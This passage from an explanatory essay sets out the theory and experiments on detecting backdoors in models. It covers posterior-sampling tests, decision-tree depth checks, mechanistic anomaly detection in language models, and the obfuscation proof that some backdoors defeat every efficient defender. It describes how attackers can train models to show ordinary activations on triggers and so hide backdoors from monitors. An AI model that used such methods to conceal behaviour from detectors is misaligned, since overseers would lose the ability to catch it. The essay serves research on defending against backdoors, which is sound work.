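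Setting m too high is much worse than setting it too low. Apart from the logarithm, the bound is proportional to exp(2mε)/(mε), which is smallest at m = 1/(2ε), where it is about 5.4. It is 7.4 at m = 1/ε and only about 12 at m = 1/(10ε), but at m = 10/ε it is nearly 50 million, and the guarantee is worthless. A defender who doesn't know how much disagreement the attacker can tolerate should therefore overestimate ε, which lowers m.

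### What the prior does

The prior matters because the draws cannot settle near f if P gives hardly any weight to that region. For any prior, Jensen's inequality yields

E|h − f| ≤ (1/m) · log(1/W),

where W is the average of exp(−m|h − f|) over functions h drawn from P. The function f contributes its own prior probability P(f) to W, so the average distance is at most log(1/P(f))/m. If the prior gives f a probability of one in a million and m = 1/ε, the draws disagree with f on at most about 14ε of inputs on average.

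In a large class P(f) may be tiny, but functions near f count towards W as well. Here the VC dimension helps. A class of dimension d can label m points in at most O(m/d)^d ways, by a result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma, although there are 2^m conceivable labellings. Christiano and colleagues use this to build a prior that works for every f:

1. Draw m inputs from D.
2. List every labelling of those inputs that some function in the class produces.
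3. Pick one labelling from the list at random.
4. Take any function in the class that produces it.

For almost all samples of m inputs, every function that matches f on the sample is close to f everywhere. The labelling that f produces comes up with probability at least about (d/m)^d, so at least about that share of the prior lies near f. The negative logarithm of (d/m)^d is d log(m/d), and dividing by m gives the average distance stated above. A second prior, which makes the labels of m random inputs as unpredictable as possible, has the same guarantee.

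If f were drawn at random from the prior, this bound would hold on average for any prior. But the attacker chooses f, and may choose one that is very unlikely under the prior. Christiano and colleagues call it surprising that the posterior stays accurate even then, when the prior is in a sense wrong.

The defender can also avoid relying on the worst case by sampling functions from the posterior centred on f′, running them on ordinary inputs, and measuring how often they disagree with f′. The stability bound extends this measurement to f, whichever function f′ is, so the chance of losing is at most exp(4mε) times the sum of the measured disagreement and ε. If ε is one in a million, m = 1/ε, and the measured disagreement is one in 10,000, the chance of losing is at most about 0.55 per cent, regardless of the VC dimension.

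### The extra logarithm

A better prior cannot remove the logarithm from the worst-case bound. The proof uses a class of VC dimension at most d that contains (1/η)^(cd) functions, for some small η and a constant c > 0. Any two of these functions are at least 2η apart, but no more than a fixed multiple of η.

Every other function is at least 2η away from f, so the average distance from f can be η or less only if f has at least half of the posterior. But the other functions are also near f, so the weight of each relative to f falls by only a factor of exp(O(mη)). The class has so many functions that every prior must give some f a weight of at most η to a power proportional to d. For that f to have half of the posterior, mη must be at least of order d log(1/η), so η must be at least of order (d/m) log(m/d).

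The one-inclusion predictor avoids this because it discards every function that contradicts even one label in the sample, while the Boltzmann posterior only lowers the weight of those functions. Christiano and colleagues liken the posterior to learning from examples with a constant rate of wrong labels, where the learner can never completely rule out a function. The lower bound applies to arguments that combine the average distance with the stability factor, so a different analysis or test might still avoid the logarithm.

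### From the posterior to a trained network

Sampling exactly from a Boltzmann posterior over all the functions a network can compute is no more practical than building the one-inclusion graph, but Christiano and colleagues prefer it for real models because they think it will be easier to approximate. The test needs one draw from the posterior, whereas the vote needs a number of relearned functions that grows with log(1/(dε)), and the defender can look for that draw near the existing weights instead of training from scratch. They suggest sampling from a Gaussian ball around the weights, like the one Dziugaite and Roy used in 2017 to bound the error of trained networks. In the simplest version, the defender would add random noise to the weights, run the noisy network on the suspect input, and compare its answer with the original network's.

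They also hope that such a test could catch odd behaviour that f had from the start. In the indicator example, the test rejects the one input on which the honest f outputs 1. This counts as a false alarm in the game, but a bank might want to know about an honest classifier that treats one applicant in a million differently.

The proof doesn't extend to the Gaussian version. The factor exp(2mε) depends on the distance between f and f* as functions, and two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights. So the ball around the weights of f* may contain quite different functions from the ball around the weights of f. An attacker who expects the test could also look for weights at which the backdoor still works after noise is added.

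Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the proposal, although a small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), also detects triggers by sampling networks around the suspect one. Its sampler starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step lowers the loss on a set of trusted examples, pulls the weights back towards their starting values, and adds random noise. The resulting distribution resembles a Boltzmann posterior with a Gaussian prior around the trained weights, except that loss on trusted data replaces disagreement with f′.

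At each sampling step, they record the sampled network's loss on the suspect input, measured against the original network's answer, and its loss on each trusted input. If the network handles the suspect input normally, these losses should rise and fall together as the weights change. A low correlation marks the input as a likely trigger.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset with five per cent of the training data poisoned. They scored each defence on a scale where 1 means stopping every attack without reducing accuracy and 0.5 means achieving nothing. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score. With only 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the scores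 fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

A random triggered input looked more suspicious than a random clean one at least 98 per cent of the time on backdoored language models of two and eight billion parameters. This was also true for a model whose backdoor training had hidden the trigger from detectors that read internal activations.

These results give the Gaussian proposal some indirect support. Keenan and colleagues observed that when the weights change, the loss tends to jump more on triggered inputs than on clean ones, and they suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features. In a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully, they found that the backdoor lay largely in directions along which the weights can change without affecting clean inputs. A sampler moves most freely in those directions, so it should disturb the backdoor before anything else. But they did not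 report how often a single sampled network changes its answer on a trigger, which the Boltzmann test depends on. Their own statistic was unstable with fewer than 100 draws and settled at about 250.

The method is slow for a monitor but fast compared with retraining. With 1,000 draws on one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input on the smaller language model and 26 seconds on the larger, while detectors that read activations took about a tenth of a second on the smaller one. The method also needs trusted inputs, which the defender in the game doesn't have. That may matter little, since at most a share ε of the game's random draws are triggers. In one image experiment, when Keenan and colleagues made one per cent of the trusted set triggered images, the chance of ranking a triggered input above a clean one fell only from 98.4 to 97.9 per cent.

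None of the attackers in these experiments trained a backdoor against this detector. The hidden backdoor, for instance, was optimised to evade a detector based on activations. The attacker in the formal game knows the defender's strategy before moving, and the sampling method has not yet been tested against such an attacker.

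## The case for reading the function's structure

A defender with white-box access can examine how the suspect function computes its answer on a particular input, which is information that relearning and sampling don't use. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. They argue that defending a class of functions can be strictly easier than learning it, and support the claim with two artificial classes and a natural one, decision trees.

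### Easy to defend, hard to learn

The artificial classes rely on a random oracle, an idealised device that any program can call. The oracle assigns 0 or 1 at random to each string of bits and always gives the same answer for the same string. Christiano and colleagues define 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, each with its own n-bit key. To evaluate the function with key K at an input x, a program joins K and x into one string and calls the oracle on it.

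Learning such a function means searching for its key. When n is 20, thirty labelled examples almost always determine the key, because each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. But the oracle's answers for one key give no information about any other, so the learner has to try the keys one by one. It can feasibly do this for a million keys, but not for 2²⁰⁰.

A defender who accepts everything wins every game on this class. Let D be uniform on 20-bit inputs. Two functions with different keys disagree on about half of the 1,048,576 inputs, and almost certainly all 550 billion pairs disagree on more than 49 per cent. The attacker needs an f* that disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs. The class contains none, so any f* the attacker picks from it is invalid, and the defender wins whenever f* is invalid.

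The attacker also chooses D, and could concentrate it on inputs where f happens to agree with other members of the class. Christiano and colleagues do the calculation for a D chosen independently of the oracle's answers, but a counting argument covers an attacker who studies the oracle first. To beat the accept-everything defender with probability above δ, the attacker needs a valid f* for more than a 2δ share of the triggers drawn from D. For any N below √(2δ/ε), one can then pick N of these triggers such that the f* for each one differs from f at that trigger and agrees with f at the others. A table of random bits with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns almost never contains such a pattern once N reaches 3n. The defence therefore works for every D when ε is below 2δ/(9n²), which is an inverse polynomial.

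Theorem 5.3 of the paper states that, for nearly every random oracle, some class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. A fixed table of random values can replace the oracle. Once n is large, a learner that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps without the table can output fewer than 2^(1.5ⁿ) different hypotheses. Each matches a given member of the class on three quarters of the inputs with probability at most exp(−2ⁿ⁻³), so for large n almost certainly none does. But the table has 2²ⁿ entries, so it is too large to store, and the functions are no longer computable in polynomial time.

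This defender wins only because the attacker has no valid move, so the win doesn't show that anyone can detect a trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore give every function one exception. Each function in the enlarged class has a key K, a special input a and a value y, and it outputs y at a and follows the oracle everywhere else. When D is uniform, the attacker can now always move by keeping K, making x* the special input, and setting y to the opposite of f(x*). The new function differs from f only at x* and perhaps at the old special input, so it is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ.

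The defender reads the special input from the function's description and rejects if it equals the suspect input. On 20-bit inputs this fails in about one game in a million, because a randomly drawn input may be the one where f already had its exception. If D isn't uniform, the defender should also check that the suspect input is rare, for instance by looking for it in a random sample. An input with probability above ε cannot be a trigger, since f* would then differ from f too often. Learning these functions remains as hard as before, so this method detects backdoors in functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

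Random oracles don't exist, and Conjecture 5.4 concerns ordinary computation. It states that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then some class of polynomial-time computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The obvious candidate replaces the oracle with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. No efficient learner could predict these outputs, because a learner that did could be used to distinguish them from coin tosses.

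The defence is the difficult part, because pseudorandomness concerns how one function looks to somebody without its key, and two different keys may still give nearly identical functions. For example, adding a secret exception to every member of a pseudorandom family leaves the family pseudorandom but makes each member nearly identical to many others. Christiano and colleagues think adapting their proof might not be too hard, but they leave the conjecture unproved.

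### Checking a decision tree in one pass

Decision trees are less contrived. Let s be the largest number of leaves that a tree in the class may have, and let the depth of a leaf be the number of different input bits that the tree tests on the way to it. Theorem 6.1 says that when D is uniform and s is polynomial in n, the defender can win by following the suspect input down the tree and rejecting if

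2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s.

A leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs, because k particular bits must take particular values for an input to reach it. The rule therefore rejects an input when it lands in a leaf that few other inputs reach.

In the clean case, each leaf that triggers a rejection receives at most a fraction δ/s of inputs. There are at most s such leaves, so the false-alarm rate is at most δ. The defender will flag the few applicants who reach the rare leaves of an honest tree, but a tree of limited size has too few of these leaves to receive many applicants.

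In the backdoored case, let k be the depth that x* reaches in f and k* the depth it reaches in f*. Every input that shares x*'s leaf in both trees gets the label f(x*) from one and f*(x*) from the other, so the trees disagree on all of them. Fixing at most k + k* bits is enough to put an input in both leaves. Therefore

2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵏ* ≤ Pr[x reaches both leaves] ≤ ε.

The attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random, so by the argument for the clean case, 2⁻ᵏ is greater than δ/s with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by 2⁻ᵏ then gives 2⁻ᵏ* less than εs/δ. If ε is below δ²/s², this is less than δ/s, and the defender rejects. The defence works because a tree needs many tests to treat a tiny group of inputs differently, and the defender can see those tests on the path.

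For trees with up to s = 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, δ/s is 10⁻⁵, which lies between 2⁻¹⁷ and 2⁻¹⁶, so the defender rejects at depth 17 or more. Because depths are whole numbers, the false-alarm rate is at most 1,000/2¹⁷, or about 0.76 per cent. The theorem requires ε below 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose the bank's classifier is such a tree over 40 yes-or-no questions, with all 1.1 trillion sets of answers equally likely. A disagreement rate just under 10⁻¹⁰ lets Snoogle change the decision for up to 109 sets of answers. If the honest tree decides x* after five questions, Snoogle could replace that leaf with a chain of 29 more questions that only answers matching x* get through. This changes the decision for only 64 sets of answers, so the backdoor is valid. But the tree now decides x* after 34 questions, so the bank rejects. No redesign of the tree could hide the backdoor from this check, because any valid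 f* must ask at least 29 questions before it decides x*.

The check evaluates the tree once and uses no random examples, whereas learning algorithms for trees generally need a number of labels that grows at least linearly. The check is faster, but it requires a stricter limit on the attacker. About 8,300 bits can describe any tree in this example, so the VC dimension is at most about 8,300. With unlimited time, the vote would guarantee 99 per cent confidence for any ε up to about 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is 800 times the check's limit.

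The proof uses the uniform distribution twice. The first use is to equate a leaf's depth with its rarity, which can fail badly for realistic data. Suppose an application records four facts, each with 1,024 equally likely options, and stores each fact as 1,024 bits of which exactly one is 1. Four questions are then enough to single out one combination in 1.1 trillion. If the honest classifier refuses everyone, Snoogle can approve a single combination with a tree of depth four, and the depth check will accept it. The bank could repair this step by measuring how many random applications reach the leaf instead of counting questions.

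The inequality for the two leaves also requires the bits to be independent, though each bit need not be equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the bits are correlated, two common leaves may overlap on very few inputs, so the proof no longer shows that the leaf in f* is rare. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast checks exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even for non-uniform inputs, but they don't prove it.

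### A backdoor that no single gate reveals

The same idea suggests a defence for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits through AND and OR gates. The defender would run the formula on the suspect input, record which pair of bits each gate receives, and reject if some gate receives a pair that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defence.

The original function f is simply xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. The backdoored formula computes a chain of values, starting with g₁ = x₁ and continuing with

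gₖ = (gₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ for k = 2, …, n − 1.

Its output is gₙ₋₁. If xₙ is 1, every stage discards the previous value and returns xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, the same as for f. If xₙ is 0, every stage returns gₖ₋₁ AND xₖ. The output is then 1 only if all of x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are 1, while f outputs 0. The two formulas therefore disagree on exactly one input, a string of n − 1 ones followed by a zero.

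With 40 bits, a random input has a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being the trigger. Yet every gate receives each of the four possible pairs of bits on at least an eighth of inputs, because xₙ is 1 on half of all inputs, and on that half each gₖ behaves like a fresh coin toss. The gates therefore regularly receive the same pairs that they receive on the trigger. The trigger is unusual because xₙ is 0 while every value in the chain is 1, and this combination cannot be seen at any single gate.

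Read's example rules out any defence that judges each gate separately by how common its inputs are, but not more elaborate defences. The backdoored formula is equivalent to (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁), where the first bracket is 1 on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, one of which is the trigger. A defender who rewrote the formula this way would catch the backdoor, as Christiano and colleagues suggest. Comparing distant parts of the original formula would also work here, since the trigger is the only input on which xₙ is 0 and gₙ₋₁ is 1. But a general defence needs a way to find a revealing rewrite or comparison for any formula an attacker might write, and the paper doesn't supply one. For circuits of any polynomial size, obfuscation makes an efficient general defence impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

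Christiano and colleagues also consider formulas in Question 7.1. They ask whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, which compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. A positive answer would provide a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and they consider finding such a class a central challenge.

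Half of the answer to Question 7.1 has been known since Kearns and Valiant showed that shallow circuits are hard to learn if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Anyone can cube a random number modulo a large product N of two primes, but recovering the number from its cube is believed to be infeasible without the factors of N. A shallow circuit with the right secret built in can recover it, given some easily computed powers of the cube. Anyone can generate labelled examples for such a circuit by cubing random numbers, so a fast learning algorithm for these circuits could be used to compute cube roots. No comparable result settles whether shallow circuits are defendable. The question seems to be open, though a recent answer could easily have been overlooked.

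### Looking for unusual activity in neural networks

Researchers can measure whether a neural network's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on normal inputs, even though the network has no leaf whose depth a defender could measure. This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed it in 2022 for a model that predicts what cameras guarding a diamond will show. The aim is to separate predictions in which the diamond stays in its vault from those in which somebody tampers with the cameras. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the general goal as flagging outputs that a model produces for "unusual reasons", without requiring a human to understand those reasons.

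Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many detectors of this kind. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on question-answering tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names for a reliable character, "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 other names, for "Bob". The detectors learned normal activity from easy questions with Alice's names, then had to tell the two characters apart on harder questions with names absent from their training data.

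The simplest detectors measured how far the network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, were from those on the trusted examples. Others, closer to the idea of a mechanistic defence, estimated how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the model's answer. Attention heads are components that move information between words. Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random Bob prompt as more suspicious than a random Alice prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

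The extra information about mechanism brought no reliable gain. With the same distance measure, activations alone averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, while the estimated effects averaged 0.83 and 0.64. EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, had earlier reported in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The two kinds of detector did pick up partly different things. The estimated effects sometimes performed modestly above chance where activations did not, but simply combining the two didn't help.

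Performance varied much more between tasks than between methods. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task scored at least 0.97 on both models. On judging a text's sentiment, the best scored 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and the average detector did no better than guessing. Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on several tasks, which explains some of its poor scores, but sentiment was not one of those tasks.

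EleutherAI found that the distance between the average activations for Alice prompts and for Bob prompts largely explained the scores. This suggests that the detectors responded more to how differently the model represented the two kinds of prompt than to a change in how it worked out its answer. In an earlier version of the task, where every normal prompt carried the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, EleutherAI had obtained an average score of 0.95. Detection became harder on most tasks when Johnston and colleagues introduced more names, which supports their suspicion that some of the earlier success came from recognising the name.

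Harmless inputs can also look unusual because they are new. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher expects constant false alarms for this reason, and adds that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm. The formal game avoids the problem because the clean input comes from the same distribution as the defender's examples. Johnston and colleagues accidentally created the problem in their science questions, where over 99 per cent of the easy examples had the answer "true" and over 99 per cent of the hard ones "false". No detector scored above 0.64 on those questions with Mistral. But the best detector scored 0.99 on the same model with questions about city populations, which had a similar imbalance.

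These experiments also differ from the game in that Bob's names were common in the training data and the detectors had trusted examples. They therefore test the general idea of reading a network's internals rather than the theorems. Detectors have done better on planted backdoors, at least when nobody tried to hide them. In 2024, Anthropic tested a detector on language models trained to misbehave on certain prompts. The detector was built from the difference in activations between opposite answers to generic questions, such as whether the assistant is helpful, and it scored above 0.99. A related detector, built from common misconceptions and true statements instead, averaged only 0.64 in Johnston and colleagues' tests on Mistral.

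An attacker who expects a defence of this sort can train the model to produce ordinary activations on triggers, much as Read's formula gives every gate ordinary inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested four activation-based detectors on backdoored versions of their smaller language model. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned it well, all four scored above 0.94. When the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer, three scored between 0.45 and 0.58, and the fourth scored 0.76. They also hid a backdoor deliberately, using a training penalty that applied whenever activations on triggered and clean prompts were easy to separate. The detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on this backdoor, so the worst one usually ranked triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones.

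## The case that obfuscation defeats every efficient defender

Read's formula and the specially trained language models hide a backdoor from particular detectors, so a cleverer detector might still find it. For general circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor from all efficient detectors at once. Their Theorem 5.5 says that if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. (ARC's companion piece numbers the theorem 5.2.)

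Against this attack, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess at random. For any polynomial p, no polynomial-time strategy wins with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large. The functions f and f* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so ε = 2⁻ⁿ. Efficient defendability caps ε at some inverse polynomial, but 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below every such cap, so no cap rules out this attack.

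### Punctured keys and obfuscated circuits

The attack uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its key K. The circuit C_K computes this function. The attacker must also be able to "puncture" the key at a chosen input x*. A punctured key gives the correct output on every other input, but the function's output at x* still looks like a random bit, even to someone who has the punctured key.

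Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how this is possible in a 1986 paper. Their construction starts from a generator that stretches one random-looking string, called a seed, into two. The key K is the seed at the top of a binary tree, and the generator turns each seed into the two seeds below it. The bits of the input give a path down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, and the function outputs one bit of the seed at the end of that path.

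With 20-bit inputs, the tree's bottom row has 1,048,576 seeds. To puncture K at x*, its owner discards K and keeps only the 20 seeds that branch off the path to x*, one at each level. These are enough to compute every seed in the bottom row except the one for x*. That seed stays hidden because the two halves of the generator's output look like independent random strings, so knowing one half doesn't help anyone find the other. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function, so puncturing needs no further assumption.

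An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit as another circuit with the same behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient test can tell which one was obfuscated. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that, with unlimited time, an obfuscator could list all the circuits of the given size that compute the same function and output the first in alphabetical order. Equivalent circuits of the same size would then have identical obfuscations. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator that runs in polynomial time, under well-studied hardness assumptions.

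Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alone is not enough to hide a backdoor. It gives no guarantee about two circuits that disagree on even one input, and f and f* must disagree at x*. Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted that iO's guarantees are too weak to make a backdoor undetectable to someone with white-box access. The proof of Theorem 5.5 uses a pseudorandom function to make up for this weakness.

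### The attack

The attacker plays the game as follows.

1. It takes D to be uniform over n-bit strings, picks a random key K, and commits to f = iO(C_K).
2. Chance draws the trigger x*.
3. The attacker punctures K at x*. It then writes a circuit that outputs the opposite of C_K(x*) at x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. The obfuscation of this circuit is f*.

The resulting f* is valid because it agrees with f on every input except x*. The attacker picks f at random here, but as in the shattered-set attack, it could instead commit to whichever f the defender's strategy handles worst.

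This f* resembles the functions that Christiano and colleagues use to separate defence from learning, namely random functions with one exception. In their example, the defender wins by reading the special input from the function's description. The circuit for f* also contains a special input, but the obfuscator has rewritten the circuit, so the defender cannot efficiently tell whether x* is special.

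### Why the two cases look the same

The proof uses an intermediate function, f̃. To make it, the attacker would write the same circuit as for f* but store the correct value C_K(x*) at x* instead of the opposite one, and then obfuscate the result. The circuit treats x* as a special case, yet f̃ computes exactly the same function as f. The proof then connects the clean case to the backdoored case through a chain of pairs:

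(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*)

The sign ≈ means that no polynomial-time test can tell the two pairs apart with more than a negligible advantage, which is one that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial.

Replacing x by x* needs no assumption. The attacker committed to f before x* was drawn at random, so x*, like x, is a random input independent of f. The pairs (f, x) and (f, x*) therefore have exactly the same distribution.

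Replacing f by f̃ relies on iO, which applies because the two underlying circuits agree on every input. The circuits must also have the same size, so the attacker has to pad C_K with idle gates, which the proof leaves implicit. The defender sees x*, the input that the circuit for f̃ treats specially, so the iO guarantee must hold even for a tester who has extra information about the two circuits. Standard definitions allow for this, including the one in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025), where whoever writes the circuits may pass "auxiliary information" to the tester.

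Replacing f̃ by f* relies on puncturing, and therefore on one-way functions. The two underlying circuits differ only in one stored bit. Suppose some defender could tell f̃ from f*. Then someone with x*, the punctured key and a bit b could test whether b is C_K(x*) or a coin toss by storing b in the circuit, obfuscating the circuit and running the defender's test on the result. The defender would be given f̃ if b is C_K(x*), and f̃ or f* with equal probability if b is a coin toss. This would distinguish C_K(x*) from a coin toss with half of the defender's advantage, which puncturing makes infeasible. The test has to be efficient and includes running the obfuscator, so the slow alphabetical obfuscator would not work here.

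The defender's chance of winning is one half plus half the total advantage along the chain. Suppose no efficient test has an advantage above one in a million against either the obfuscator or the punctured key. The defender's total advantage is then at most three in a million, so its chance of winning is at most 0.5000015.

The proof that the attack works requires puncturing the key, but the attacker doesn't have to puncture it. A circuit for f* that contained the full key K and the same exception at x* would compute the same function as the punctured version. If the two circuits were padded to the same size, their obfuscations would be indistinguishable.

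The theorem also rules out an efficient way to correct the model's output on every input, since comparing the corrected output with f′(x′) would detect the trigger.

### Why an unlimited defender still wins

Theorem 4.1 also covers circuits, and with unlimited time the defender wins almost every game against this attack. Suppose inputs have 128 bits and a billion bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. The VC dimension d is then at most a billion. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, a defender who uses the vote loses with probability at most 15dε, which is less than one in 10²⁸.

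Against this attack, an unlimited defender could also try all 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, until one reproduced the suspect function's labels on 300 random inputs. If the pseudorandom function behaves like a table of coin tosses, only the right key will pass this check. The defender would then compute C_K(x′) and reject if it differed from f′(x′). A few hundred labels therefore contain all the information the defender needs, but no efficient method can extract it.

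Theorem 4.1 depends only on how much information a defender must gather, which is modest for polynomial-size circuits, while Theorem 5.5 concerns the time needed to use that information. Christiano and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the same gap for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model err), where defence can be possible in principle but computationally hard.

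Theorem 5.5 must rest on an unproven assumption. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, a defender could quickly find a small circuit that fits any sample of labels. Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable and, by Corollary 5.2, efficiently defendable.

### How strange the honest function must be

The attacker's choice of f is extreme. In the bank example, the honest classifier would approve or refuse each applicant as if by tossing a coin, and Snoogle would have obfuscated it before delivery. The game allows this, but a bank would not knowingly buy such a classifier.

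The attack depends on this strangeness, because obfuscating f* doesn't help the attacker when f is easy to learn. The voting defence uses the function class only to predict f, so f* doesn't have to belong to the class. If the honest classifier is one of the rectangles that the bank can learn quickly, Snoogle can deliver any obfuscated circuit as f* and the bank still gets a confidence of about 1 − 60ε, because the rectangle learner needs only the circuit's labels.

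The limit on defenders is weaker when the classifier is only partly unpredictable. Suppose the honest classifier follows a simple rule for 99 per cent of applicants but decides the remaining one per cent by a pseudorandom function. Snoogle can use the attack when x* falls among the one per cent, and give up otherwise. By the same proof, no efficient defender can have a confidence noticeably above 99.5 per cent. This limit matters much less to the bank than a limit of 50 per cent.

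The theorem also applies to neural networks if they are large and deep enough to simulate the circuits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert a network into a Boolean circuit and a circuit back into a network, with a small rounding error. Some choice of weights therefore implements the attack, although ordinary training may never produce it.

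### Backdoors that escape inspection of the model

The defender in Theorem 5.5 is given the trigger and still fails. Researchers have proved that static detection can fail with much simpler models or weaker assumptions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove one such result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), and the table compares it with those of Goldwasser and colleagues and Kalavasis and colleagues. "Lattice problems" include finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on their difficulty. A "planted clique" is a group of mutually linked points that somebody has hidden in a random graph.

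| Result | Models covered | Inspector's access | Assumption | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist | No efficient inspector can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, and seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine networks | One hidden layer of random features | White-box, plus the training data | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | No efficient inspector can tell the models apart |
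| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU networks | One hidden layer of random features | White-box, plus the training data | Planted cliques are hard to detect | No efficient inspector can tell the models apart |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its maker obfuscates after training | White-box | One-way functions and iO exist | No efficient inspector can tell the models apart, and seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones |
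| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some limits on later layers | White-box | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for keeping the backdoor exclusive | Even an unlimited inspector has only a small advantage |

Goldwasser and colleagues' general result shows that even an inspector who reads the whole backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But they do not disguise the backdoor's mechanism, so the inspector can see that it is there. A runtime defender with white-box access could run a suspect input through that mechanism and see whether it activates.

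Their white-box backdoors are well hidden but easy to copy, since anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other. They left open whether a backdoor could both escape white-box inspection and resist copying. Kalavasis and colleagues achieve both, provided that honest companies also obfuscate their networks, because otherwise an obfuscated network would stand out. Their proof, like that of Theorem 5.5, uses pseudorandomness where iO gives no guarantee. They also extend white-box undetectability to language models, under the additional assumption that the attacker can hide a secret code in an ordinary-looking prompt.

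A backdoor that escapes static detection may still be easy to catch at runtime. The backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues responds only if certain low-order digits of the input exactly match a secret pattern. If the bank randomized those digits, a triggered application would almost certainly return to its honest decision. The bank could treat a changed decision as a warning, since such small changes should rarely affect an honest classifier. But Snoogle could prepare for this test. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make their own general backdoor survive small changes to the input.

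Bogdanov and colleagues go further than the others by allowing the inspector unlimited time. In their networks, the first layer compresses n input numbers into m numbers, and the inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is on the order of one per cent. The bound is nearly exact, because an inspector can gain about that much by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights. This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

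This result doesn't conflict with Theorem 4.1 because it concerns a different kind of backdoor. In the game, f* differs from a particular f at the trigger. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one to which the network gives almost the same output. Someone with such a backdoor in a face-recognition system, for example, might be able to produce a false match. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but honest networks contain them too, so finding one doesn't show that a network has a backdoor. The attacker can efficiently find a pair for any input, whereas nobody else can efficiently find even one.

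Undetectability also doesn't tell us how much an attacker gains from a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that for the cosine networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, an outsider can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's own. The attacker would therefore hardly need the backdoor, even though an inspector couldn't detect it. The 2026 claims that similar undetectability extends to ordinarily trained image classifiers have weaker support. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, for example, conjecture it in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) but don't prove it.

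### Whether impractical obfuscation matters

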